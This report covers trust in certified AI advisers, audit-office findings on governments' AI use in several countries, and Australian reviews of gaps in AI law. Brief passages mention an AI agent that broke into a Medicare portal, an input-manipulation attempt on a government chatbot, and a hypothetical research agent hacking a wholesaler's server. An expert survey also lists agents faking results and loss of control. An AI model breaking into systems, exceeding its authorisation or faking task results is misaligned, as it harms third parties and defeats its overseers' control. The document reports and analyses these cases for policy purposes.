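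Each participant saw one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot: one had no seal, one had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections, and one came with a mathematical proof that it took account of clients' goals and attitude to risk. The fourth was a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
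|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no seal | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Holger Müller, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The seals had almost no effect. Among the three FinBot groups, the type of assurance accounted for 0.3% of the variation in the money invested and 0.3% of the variation in trust. Chance could easily explain the differences in investment, including in a test based on ranks, so they are weak evidence for Tausch and colleagues' speculation that seals may influence people unconsciously. The researchers point to the median investment, which was €15,000 higher with the proof than without a seal.

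The proof did raise people's ratings of how well they understood FinBot, from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. Some of them may have been overconfident, since the researchers hadn't explained formal verification in any detail.

Participants gave Müller about €8,000 more than they gave the FinBot without a seal, a small effect (0.27 standard deviations). The paper describes this as a comparison with all three FinBots, but its statistics fit a comparison with only the one without a seal. Compared with all three, Müller received about €5,600 more.

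The researchers then told half of the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, a very large effect. This was weak evidence of the adviser's skill, because it was a single result and participants had been told that the market was partly responsible. It still affected their trust far more than a proof did, which had hardly any effect.

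One limit of the experiment is that nobody could lose real money. Another is that the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects that explained at least about 2% of the variation, so they could have missed smaller ones. They also described each seal honestly, telling people, for example, that the TÜV certificate didn't ensure that FinBot worked correctly. A company advertising its certificate would probably leave that out, and might persuade more customers.

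Other studies have found mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which labels increased trust in AI and another, led by Magdalena Wischnewski, in which they didn't. Wischnewski's participants rated a seal for mathematical proof as more important than seals for transparency or training data, but seeing a proof seal didn't increase their trust. Tausch and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. People can call seals important without trusting AI more when they see one, so the Melbourne study, in which 83% of people said safeguards would increase their trust, probably overstates the effect.

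One explanation for the mixed results is that a label reassures people who are unsure about a system but adds nothing once they trust it. If so, labels are most valuable to sellers whom customers doubt. Those doubts are sometimes justified, so a lenient certifier could do the most harm by approving these sellers.

The evidence on explanations is mostly correlational. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that in the United Arab Emirates, explainability predicted people's trust in AI. Tausch and colleagues accept that explanations can help people judge a system, but point out that the user still has to do the judging. An explanation is most useful to someone who can check it. A loan applicant who is told she was rejected for a missed payment knows whether she missed one, but most savers couldn't tell whether FinBot's reasons for choosing a bond fund were good.

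### Too much trust and too little

Misplaced trust is also called overtrust, and unjustified mistrust is called undertrust. A saver overtrusts a bad FinBot if she leaves her money with it after five lucky years. She undertrusts a good one if she drops it because the whole market fell, and she may miss the recovery.

Gillespie and colleagues found signs of overtrust at work. Among employees who use AI, 66% admitted relying on its output without evaluating it, although 24% said they did so only rarely, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Undertrust is harder to detect in a survey. Finns may be too suspicious of AI, or Nigerians too trusting, but we can't tell from the survey because the researchers didn't measure how good the systems in each country were.

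A seal can cause overtrust if people think it covers more than it does. In 1999, Houston and Taylor found that WebTrust, a seal covering online shops' business and security practices, also raised shoppers' expectations of the products, which the seal did not cover. The same could easily happen with hiring software. If the vendor gets a certificate for its management system, the retailer may conclude that the software treats applicants fairly and stop looking for bias. The software would be no more reliable, and the retailer would be less likely to notice its mistakes.

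A human reviewer can have the same effect. In the Melbourne study, 84% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a person could correct or overrule it. But suppose a model flags 1,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, and 100 of them are honest. An official who reviews all 1,000 but sees only the flag cannot tell which are honest. If he clears ten at random, on average one will be honest and nine fraudulent. The other 99 honest claimants still lose their benefits, although the department can truthfully say that a human reviewed every case. An official with access to the claimants' earnings records might clear most of the 100.

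*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels that mark images as AI-generated, found that users easily lost trust in the labels when some were wrong. Trust in certificates for AI systems may be harder to lose, because people can often see that a photograph is mislabeled, while a rejected job applicant rarely finds out that certified software made a mistake.

### Does assurance increase adoption?

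Governments promote assurance partly because they expect it to increase trust in AI, and expect people to adopt AI faster if they trust it. The UK's market forecast depends on barriers to adoption coming down. The experiments give little support to the idea that assurance increases trust, at least for consumers.

There is more evidence for the second step, from trust to use. In the Melbourne study, the correlation between trust in AI and use of it was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 934 people and also found that those who trusted AI more used it more often and for more purposes. In the FinBot experiment, trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much money people invested.

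None of these findings shows that trust led people to use AI. People who try AI and find it helpful may come to trust it. Income may also affect both trust and use, since people with high incomes were about twice as likely as those with low incomes to trust AI and much more likely to use it.

Gillespie and colleagues tried to separate the influences on trust with a statistical model. The strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined the belief that existing safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. The coefficients were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. Gillespie and colleagues call these "drivers" of trust, but they also say that their modelling doesn't establish causes.

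The 0.62 probably doesn't reflect actual safeguards. In the same survey, 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Since 43% thought the safeguards adequate, at least a quarter of respondents thought so without knowing of any such rule. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the EU's AI Act had come into force there a few months earlier. In Germany, the share of people who considered regulation adequate fell from 41% in 2022 to 31% in 2024, the period in which the EU adopted the Act. Few of its duties applied yet, so this is a poor test of the law, but passing it evidently didn't reassure Germans.

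Use can also grow while trust falls. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In the United States, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of people who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was still rising while views of AI were becoming more negative. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, and that more Americans expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. A lack of trust hasn't stopped use from growing, though it might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more.

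In the Melbourne study, 27% of employees never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. That 12% is about 3% of all employees, so even if assurance persuaded all of them to use AI, the share who use it at work would rise only from 73% to 76%. Distrust was a more common reason in some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15–20% of non-users gave it. Distrust may also lead some users to use AI less.

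The claim is more plausible for organisations that buy AI. A bank can employ someone to read an audit, and it has more to lose than a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Groves and colleagues describe a consultancy that asked its supplier to get certified, which fits the claim, but one example can't show how many purchases depend on assurance. Tausch and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with professional buyers, who may better understand the value of a proof.

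More adoption is a poor measure of success, because good assurance should put buyers off bad products. A government could test whether it does by giving a random half of its purchasing teams independent audits of the products on offer, then comparing what the two halves buy. If assurance works, the teams with audits should choose reliable products more often and reject more unreliable ones, even if they buy less AI overall.

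## What did audit offices find in governments' own use of AI?

Governments run many AI systems themselves. In most countries, how well they do it can be checked by a national audit office, an independent public body that audits the government and reports to parliament. The law usually entitles its staff to see official documents and question officials, so they don't need permission as METR does from Anthropic. Audit offices also don't compete for business from the departments they examine, and they normally publish their findings. Their reports are therefore unusually good evidence of how safeguards work in practice.

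An audit office can rarely force a department to change anything. It makes recommendations, the government replies, and members of parliament can press for action. In the Netherlands, parliament's digital affairs committee sent the Court of Audit more than 30 questions about its reports of May 2026 and received written answers by 9 June (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Of the five links that a safeguard needs, audit offices are strong on access but rely on politicians for consequences.

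Audit offices examine government, so they can look at software that a department buys but not at software that private businesses use, such as a bank's credit-scoring model or a retailer's hiring software. They also don't always use their full powers. For several of the audits below, they mostly reported public bodies' answers to a questionnaire, which is weaker evidence than a test of a system.

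### Twelve countries, nine topics

The broadest of these audits is the *Parallel Audit on AI*, published in March 2026 by EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices. Israel's office led the work, and those of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part. Between May 2024 and December 2025, they used a shared list of more than 92 questions on nine topics they had chosen by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff and language technology.

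The table shows the answers most relevant to safeguards. EUROSAI gives percentages and doesn't say which country gave which answer. The counts here are calculated from those percentages and the number of countries that replied.

| Topic | Question | Countries answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Has the government published AI guidelines? | 5 of 10 |
| Guidelines | Does it have guidance or rules on ethical problems such as bias and privacy violations? | 6 of 8 |
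| Guidelines | Must developers of AI for public use carry out a bias audit before deployment? | 2 of 9 |
| Security | Are there mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for people who work on AI projects? | 3 of 10 |
| Security | Are there policies or rules on data privacy in AI specifically? | 4 of 10 |
| Projects | Has the government surveyed AI use across its sectors? | 5 of 10 |
| Projects | Does it have ways to monitor and evaluate the results of AI projects? | 4 of 9 |
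| Projects | Has AI made the public sector more productive? | 7 of 9, and partly in one more |

Every country that answered has a body in charge of AI regulation, and most have ethical guidance, but few require anyone to test a system before use. Where testing is not required, officials may have guidance that a model for flagging benefit claims must not discriminate, but nobody has to check whether it does. EUROSAI similarly concludes that governments often treat ethics as a commitment to principles rather than something to test.

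When the auditors asked how governments handle ethical risks, only one of six countries explicitly mentioned human oversight. The question was open-ended, so the other five may well have human oversight too.

Six of seven countries named data leaks and unauthorised access as a main risk of AI projects, yet only three of ten make security protocols and training compulsory for the staff involved. Five of six reported no cybersecurity incidents in government AI projects over the past year. The sixth reported one case, involving a chatbot that had a weakness that could have let someone put it out of service, and an attempt to manipulate the chatbot through its input. The chatbot was not yet in use, and the weakness has since been fixed. These low numbers aren't very reassuring, because a European agency would also have reported no incidents if its detection were as poor as that of Services Australia,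 which didn't notice that an AI agent had broken into its Medicare portal.

Seven of nine countries said their AI projects had raised productivity, but five of nine said they had no way to monitor and evaluate results. If the same nine countries answered both questions, at least three reported gains they had no way to measure. Some of the gains are surely real, and one country put its savings at €20.4 million in 2022. The other countries may be relying on the impressions of officials who chose the tools.

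Of six countries that listed their indicators, five measure productivity, workload or the use of resources, but only two measure accuracy, for example through error rates, and one measures security. A benefits office that counts only the hours it saves would record a wrongly refused claim as a success if the official handled it quickly.

### How far to trust the joint audit

With so few countries, one answer can change a percentage a lot. When EUROSAI reports that 17% of six countries raised some problem, that is one country. The answers also come largely from the governments themselves, and a government can truthfully say it has guidelines whether it has published a two-page leaflet or a detailed manual.

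The answers also differ in when they were given and which parts of government they cover. The first findings came in December 2024 and the last in October 2025. Some offices looked mainly at central government, and Switzerland's strategy may apply only to its federal administration. EUROSAI reprints six countries' own reports, so readers can check the details for those. Of the other six countries, one was due to publish a report later in 2026 and five had not confirmed that they would publish one.

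The auditors asked how many government AI projects had undergone a formal assessment of ethical risks, how many process personal or sensitive data, and how often governments evaluate their projects. The chapters on guidelines, security and projects contain no figures for any of these. EUROSAI explains that some audit offices couldn't get answers to every question. If a government can't tell its own auditors how many of its projects have had a risk assessment, it probably doesn't have that figure.

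### Do governments know what AI they use?

The Estonian government's public list contained more than 130 AI tools. In May 2025, however, the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* reported only about 30 in the organisations that answered its survey, and most of these were still being tested.

The full text, which EUROSAI reprints, explains much of the difference. The ministry in charge hadn't updated the list for two or three years, and it still included tools that nobody used any more. Specialists also doubted that some of the listed tools were AI, mainly because the tools couldn't learn. The survey was incomplete too, as only 48 of the 58 organisations the auditors wrote to replied. The true number is therefore uncertain, but the list was clearly unreliable.

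The Estonian auditors count software that can't adapt as automation, not AI. That distinction is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but it would be a bad way to decide which systems need safeguards. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and made unlawful claims against hundreds of thousands of people. A list meant to protect the public should include systems based on their effects on people, whatever technology they use.

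Lithuania had no national list of the AI systems used in government. Thirteen of its 14 ministries replied to the auditors, and none of those 13 collected data on AI in the information systems and registers it managed, according to the National Audit Office of Lithuania's *Management of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2025).

Auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales examined ten agencies that make more significant use of AI, as part of a 2026 review of internal controls. All ten keep an AI register, but IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, a trade press article, reports that only four record the AI they have formally assessed and that the rest of their AI is in no inventory. It isn't clear whether four agencies list only their assessed tools or six leave those tools out, but the registers are incomplete either way. Most of the agencies also don't track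 their AI spending centrally, so they can't use their bills to find the missing tools. Some said that staff were using generative AI tools without authorisation, and these tools are especially unlikely to be in a register.

The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (October 2024) that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, and that only 5% of these systems were in the national algorithm register.

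That figure makes the Dutch government look worse than it was. Five per cent of 433 is about 22 systems, but the 433 included 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had stopped using. The full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Court of Audit), counted only 120 in use. If all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the share was about 18%. Organisations also only had to register systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, a summary of the report.

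The register has since grown from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). These totals include local authorities' entries and algorithms that aren't AI, so they can't be used to update the 5%.

### Does anyone assess the risks?

If only high-risk systems have to be registered, which systems get registered depends on who rates the risk. In the Netherlands, the organisations rated their own systems. They rated most of them as minimal risk, although they told the auditors that they hadn't weighed the risks of more than half of them. One organisation, quoted in van Noordt's (2024) slides on the Court's findings, had called its simpler systems "minimal" before doing any proper classification, and said "we expect we'll have to reclassify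 some systems".

The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said the rules give organisations an incentive to choose the lowest category because it carries fewer requirements. Canadian departments have the same incentive when they score their own impact assessments. DataGuidance reports that some of the Dutch systems would have counted as prohibited under the AI Act, though no organisation had described any of its systems that way. These may have been honest mistakes, since the Act was only a few months old, but mistakes that serious suggest that someone other than the organisation using a system should check its classification.

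In Lithuania, auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and collected details from the 22 that said they had AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 didn't identify or assess the risks of AI. None of the 22 carried out an impact assessment or had a plan to reduce the risks.

The audit suggests that this was mainly because the bodies lacked a method. They said that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them, and 19 of the 22 said there was too little national guidance on how to apply AI in practice. Nine had not put anyone in charge of their AI projects. Only one had a set process for recording where the data in its AI systems came from. Without such a record, a body would struggle to work out how a model had confused two people with the same name.

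Lithuania's responsible ministry wanted to avoid over-regulation, so it planned to put into national law only what the AI Act requires. That is a defensible aim for a small country that has to follow EU law anyway, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the fundamental rights impact assessment, don't start until December 2027. Until then, Lithuanian bodies have no duties under the Act for these systems and no method for assessing their impact on fundamental rights.

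New South Wales already has a method, its AI Assessment Framework, and its agencies mostly use it. Of the 15 projects the auditors reviewed, 13 had been assessed, and the other two were older than the framework. The comparison with Lithuania is not entirely fair, because the Australian auditors chose large agencies with more AI experience, while the Lithuanian figures cover every surveyed body that reported a project. Still, it suggests that officials will carry out assessments if someone gives them a form and expects them to fill it in. It doesn't show that the assessments are good, and four of the 15 projects had no assessment of cyber risk.

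The two older projects show that a system can escape a safeguard because it predates it. Agencies don't have to assess such systems retrospectively, but current guidance expects them to apply the framework throughout a system's life, and the auditors concluded that existing systems need an assessment too. This seems right, since an old model may fit the people it is now used on less well than a new one would. The EU's AI Act gives high-risk systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply if they are already on sale or in use when the rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design before then.

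Only one of the ten agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts. The others may find it difficult to assess AI systems later, because vendors can refuse to share test results or let agencies run their own tests if they never agreed to do so.

The New South Wales auditors also described a system with good safeguards that detects drivers who aren't wearing seatbelts. At least three people review every possible offence before a driver gets a fine. They see the photograph, so they can spot the software's mistakes, unlike an official who sees only that a model has flagged a benefit claim as fraudulent. The system also promptly deletes images that show no offence, and crops and pixelates those it passes on.

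### A police algorithm under test

Questionnaires can show that a safeguard is missing but rarely how well the existing ones work. To learn that, auditors have to examine a system in detail, as the Netherlands Court of Audit has done for several years. It developed a framework for testing algorithms in 2021 and reported on the first nine it audited in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

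This year it applied the framework to iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to look for suspicious behaviour in data from cameras and other sensors. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its May 2026 audit of the justice ministry, describes how a team that patrols the motorways uses it:

1. A camera reads the number plate of every passing car.
2. iTrechter compares the data with profiles, each describing the behaviour typical of some kind of crime, and reports a "hit" if they match.
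3. Officers decide from experience which hits to follow up. One hit doesn't entitle them to use police powers, so they also need to observe other suspicious behaviour.

The auditors checked 48 risks in four areas: governance, the data and model, privacy, and IT management. They found the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. Officers often discuss the profiles with the people who build them, so they correct mistakes quickly.

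But the police had never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for processing on this scale. The auditors later told parliament that, for about half of the profiles examined, the police hadn't explicitly justified the need for the personal data they used. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a profile flags cars that cross the border several times a week at night. It might catch smugglers, but also nurses who live on one side and work on the other. If most of these nurses are immigrants, the police will stop innocent immigrants more often than other people. The police do try to refine a profile when they notice such a problem.

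But they may not notice, because this team doesn't record what its hits lead to. Suppose officers stop 100 of the cars a profile flags and find drugs in five. If the police kept records, they could compare this 5% with the result of stopping cars at random and drop the profile if it did no better. Instead they have to rely on memory, and an officer is more likely to remember the five drivers with drugs than the 95 without, which may make a poor profile look good.

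iTrechter may also stop working before anyone fixes these problems. Its software is out of date and could fail beyond repair, and the police have intended to replace it for five years. Because of its age, they couldn't always show the auditors that it was secure.

A questionnaire would probably have missed most of this, because the police could truthfully have answered that they limit iTrechter's privacy risks. The case also differs from Lithuania's, since the police had a legal duty to carry out the missing assessment and a known method for doing so. Nobody had enforced that duty.

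The Court asked the government to improve another algorithm, which Customs uses to check exports, and rated export-control policy as only moderate (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, 2026).

Fixing an algorithm is often better than scrapping it. In its 2022 report, the Court pointed out that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. Auditors who list only the dangers of using a system can push a department towards an alternative that nobody has assessed.

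### Do the systems work?

For 35% of the AI systems they were using in 2024, Dutch organisations could not say whether the systems met expectations, in some cases because they hadn't set any goals beforehand. They said that 82 of the 141 systems they had stopped using had worked as well as expected or better, and that they had dropped these for other reasons, such as a lack of capacity to develop them further. That figure may be too high, because people can remember an abandoned project as better than it was.

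Estonia's auditors concluded that most of the country's AI tools didn't yet offer significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Seven of the nine governments in the joint audit reported productivity gains, but a government can report a gain from a few good tools even if most of its projects have achieved little.

### What did governments do about it?

The National Audit Office of Lithuania reports publicly on what happens to its recommendations. According to its *International audit* (2026), by April 2026 the government had drawn up a plan to increase computing power and plans to monitor its Lithuanian-language AI projects, and it was training staff. The government planned to set strategic goals and prepare guidance on methods by 2026–2027. Some other measures, including changes to make public bodies consider AI in their cybersecurity risk assessments, are not due until 2028–2030.

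The government has therefore started with the measures that help it build AI. Training staff first makes sense, because untrained officials can't assess much. But guidance on assessing risks costs far less than computing power, and the 22 bodies are already running their projects without that guidance.

Dutch central government bodies promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Parliament had asked the government to consider making registration a legal duty, but in September 2025 the state secretary for the interior, Eddie van Marum, decided against a legal duty for the time being. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an auditor can check, and asked the government's internal audit service to test the register's quality and completeness.

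That test could achieve more than a legal duty if the auditors look for systems that organisations have left out. A duty to register high-risk systems has little effect if an organisation can avoid it by calling a system low-risk. Auditors who check only the existing entries will also miss these systems.

New South Wales has made partial progress. In 2025 the state's auditors recommended that agencies create a central AI inventory and adopt an AI policy. A year later all ten agencies in the new audit had an inventory, though an incomplete one, and half had their own policy. The auditors now want agencies to assess all the AI systems that require it by 30 June 2027.

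### Which gaps recur, and which come from the audit?

All four national and state audits found incomplete lists of AI systems, and half of the countries in the joint audit had never surveyed their own use of AI. Missing or late risk assessments were almost as common, although New South Wales did much better than the others. The audits also repeatedly found weak evidence about results. These problems are connected, because a department that doesn't know it has a system can't assess the system's risks or measure its results.

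Other differences reflect what the auditors looked for more than how the governments performed. The Estonian office asked what was holding AI back, so it treated data protection rules mainly as an obstacle that public bodies need help with. The Lithuanian office asked whether public bodies managed AI properly, so it checked for impact assessments and found that some were missing. Estonian bodies are not necessarily better at assessing risks. Similarly, police algorithms in other countries may have the same faults as iTrechter, undetected because no audit office has tested them.

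| Country and date | Scope | Main safeguard missing | Recommendation | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve countries, March 2026 | National preparedness; 9 topics, more than 92 questions | Compulsory checks before use; evaluation of results | Publish practical guidelines, check systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards | No joint response, since the advice is addressed to twelve governments |
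| New South Wales, 2026 | 10 agencies, 15 AI projects | Complete registers; AI terms in contracts | Assess all AI systems that require it by 30 June 2027 | After similar advice in 2025, all ten agencies have a register and five have their own policy |
| Lithuania, May 2025 | 163 bodies surveyed, 22 with AI projects | Impact assessments and plans to reduce risks, at all 22 | Write guidance on methods; include AI in cybersecurity risk assessments | Training under way; guidance planned by 2026–2027, some other measures by 2028–2030 |
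| Estonia, May 2025 | 48 organisations that answered a survey | An up-to-date list of AI tools | Give public bodies guidance, training and legal advice; improve data quality | The ministry was updating its list during the audit |
| Netherlands, October 2024 | 70 organisations, 433 systems, of which 120 in use | Risk assessments for more than half the systems; register entries | Outside oversight of how organisations classify risk | A promise to register high-risk systems by the end of 2025; no legal duty for now |
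| Netherlands, May 2026 | One police algorithm, 48 risks | The data protection assessment required by law; records of what hits lead to | Extend the approval procedure to cover indirect discrimination and the lawful use of data | The police intend to replace the software |

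## What gaps did reviews of national law find?

Audit offices mostly check how public bodies manage AI under existing rules, while other reviewers ask whether those rules cover the right harms. In what officials call a gap analysis, these reviewers list the harms AI could cause and match each one to the laws and regulators that already deal with it. They look for harms that nobody has a duty to prevent, that no regulator is responsible for, or that a victim couldn't prove in court.

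Australia is a useful case because in just over two years its government proposed broad AI rules, dropped them and then promised a regulator.

### Four kinds of gap

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Australian government's independent economic advisers, recommends that each regulator start with how people use AI in its own field. The regulator should then ask whether AI makes serious harm more likely than it would otherwise be, who could reduce the risk, and whether existing law is enough, perhaps with clearer guidance or better enforcement. For example, recruiters discriminated against disabled applicants long before hiring software existed, so a regulator reviewing that software has to work out what it adds to the risk.

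The Commission distinguishes four kinds of gap, which correspond roughly to missing links in a safeguard:

| What AI changes | Example | Missing link | The Commission's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It creates a harm, or makes a rare one common | Fake sexual images of real people | Duty | A new law that applies whatever the technology |
| It does something the law forbids people to do, but the law may not apply to AI | Consumer law that leaves unclear who "manufactured" an AI product | A clear duty | Amend the wording |
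| It makes an existing offence much more common | Fraud | Enforcement | Better-funded regulators or higher penalties |
| It makes liability hard to establish | A model whose decisions nobody can explain | Consequence | Depends on the case |

### A harm that falls between regulators

Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government by an Australian charity that campaigns on AI risk, gives the example of an AI agent that someone asks to do market research and that breaks into confidential databases. Suppose the retailer asks such an agent what its competitors pay for their stock. The agent gets into a wholesaler's server and copies its contracts. A reviewer might match the harm to Australian law like this:

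| Law | Who can act on it | Problem in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking offences | Police | They generally depend on what a person meant to do, and nobody meant the agent to break in |
| Negligence | The wholesaler, by suing | It has to show who was careless and that this caused the loss, using logs that other companies hold |
| Consumer law | The consumer regulator, or a customer | It mainly protects the retailer, which bought the agent |
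| Privacy law | The privacy regulator | It covers personal information, not wholesale prices |
| A duty to test the model before release | Nobody | No such duty exists |

The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) points out that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. By contrast, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration would be responsible for an AI agent that was part of a medical device, and the aviation regulator would be responsible for one that flew aircraft.

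Reviews by individual regulators can easily miss this kind of gap. In 2025 the TGA concluded that its law was largely appropriate for AI, and it may well be right. Even if other regulators truthfully reported the same about their laws, the wholesaler would still have nobody to turn to. To find the gap, someone has to start from the harm and check every law that might apply.

### The ten guardrails of 2024

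Australia's industry department did look across the whole economy. In September 2024, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) concluded that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many laws placed duties on the businesses that used AI, not on the developers who built it, and they often applied only after someone had been harmed. The department proposed that developers and deployers of high-risk AI should have to:

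1. set up a process that makes someone accountable
2. manage risks throughout the system's life
3. protect the system, and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test it before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee it and step in
6. tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI made what they are looking at
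7. let affected people complain or contest the result
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out a conformity assessment before sale, and repeat it periodically

If hiring counted as high-risk, an applicant rejected by the retailer's software would have gained most from the sixth and seventh guardrails. She would have learned that a model was involved, and the retailer would have needed someone to handle her complaint. The tenth guardrail could have been weak, because the department was open to letting developers assess their own systems, as the EU does for hiring software.

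The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. The government could add them to existing laws one at a time, write common definitions for existing laws to adopt, or pass an AI Act with its own regulator. The first two would have been less disruptive, but existing regulators would have enforced the rules with the powers they already had. In the wholesaler's case, those powers probably wouldn't have reached the developer, while an AI Act could have.

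In November 2024, the Senate report *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommended the third option for high-risk uses. The government took 16 months to respond.

### What 64 experts thought

In August 2025, Good Ancestors published its "AI Legislation Stress Test", a survey of 64 experts in fields such as AI, law, public policy and national security. The survey's method came from the UK's National Risk Assessment. For each of five threats, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths or A$20 million in losses) in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm would be.

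| Threat | Measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | High impact if it happens (at least 41 deaths or A$200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which fail at the task or fake the result | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
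| Loss of control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. The experts thought the threats most likely to cause harm, such as unreliable agents, would generally do less damage than less likely threats. They ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority.

Good Ancestors wants an AI Act that requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and detailed information about each model. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the survey's lead author, Greg Sadler, compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws in foreign models to telling drivers to install their own airbags. He accepted that the Therapeutic Goods Administration and the aviation authority were best placed to deal with AI in their own fields, and he did not want to replace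 existing regulators.

The survey is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and an expert on machine learning may not know what Australia's hacking offences cover. A rating of "inadequate" also doesn't identify which law to change. The campaigners presented the survey as an answer to the government's call for a gap analysis, but it is only a partial one. Its claim that no regulator is in charge of general-purpose AI is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the experts' estimates and could be disproved by naming such a regulator.

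### The case for relying on existing law

The Productivity Commission had meanwhile asked the government to pause the guardrails until regulators had finished their gap analyses. Its final report in December 2025 made three objections to the 2024 proposal:

- It covered every high-risk use without first checking whether existing law, or a new law that didn't single out AI, could deal with the risk.
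- It treated all general-purpose models above some unspecified threshold as high-risk, which could have included ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.
- It regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, which don't prevent harm directly and which some industries already had to follow.

The Productivity Commission added that new AI rules discourage investment because they create uncertainty until courts have interpreted them. It cited the 2024 law on fake sexual images as a model. That law makes it a crime to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether real or fake and regardless of the tool used to make them, so it won't go out of date when the tools change.

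This approach works well when the person who does the harm is easy to identify and punish. It suits someone who chooses to share a fake image better than the retailer, who didn't choose to rob the wholesaler. The Commission accepts that some rules have to target a particular technology, such as the Australian design rules that cars must meet before anyone can import them. Sadler also used cars to argue for regulating AI developers, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether general-purpose models are like cars.

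They also disagreed about the order of work. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, wanted a quick gap analysis alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission replied that nobody could design good guardrails until the analysis was finished. Business groups generally agreed with the Commission, while unions and child-safety groups were among those who wanted dedicated AI laws sooner. The Law Council of Australia supported a gap analysis in *Harnessing data and digital technology* but had reservations about pausing the guardrails.

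The Australian government had already decided to rely on existing laws and regulators in its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. Under the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, regulators were to report gaps in the law to a new AI Safety Institute. The government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

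Some lawyers welcomed this. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School, who thought a "nuanced approach, premised on a regulatory gap-analysis" suited a technology with so many uses. In *Australia's AI Plan*, Mallesons, a law firm that advises businesses, called the plan "a green light to invest", provided companies governed their AI responsibly, but doubted that this would be the government's final position.

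Critics thought existing law didn't fit AI. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared Australia's plan to regulating drones with road rules. *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, from ADM+S, criticised the plan because liability for AI was hard to establish and courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law.

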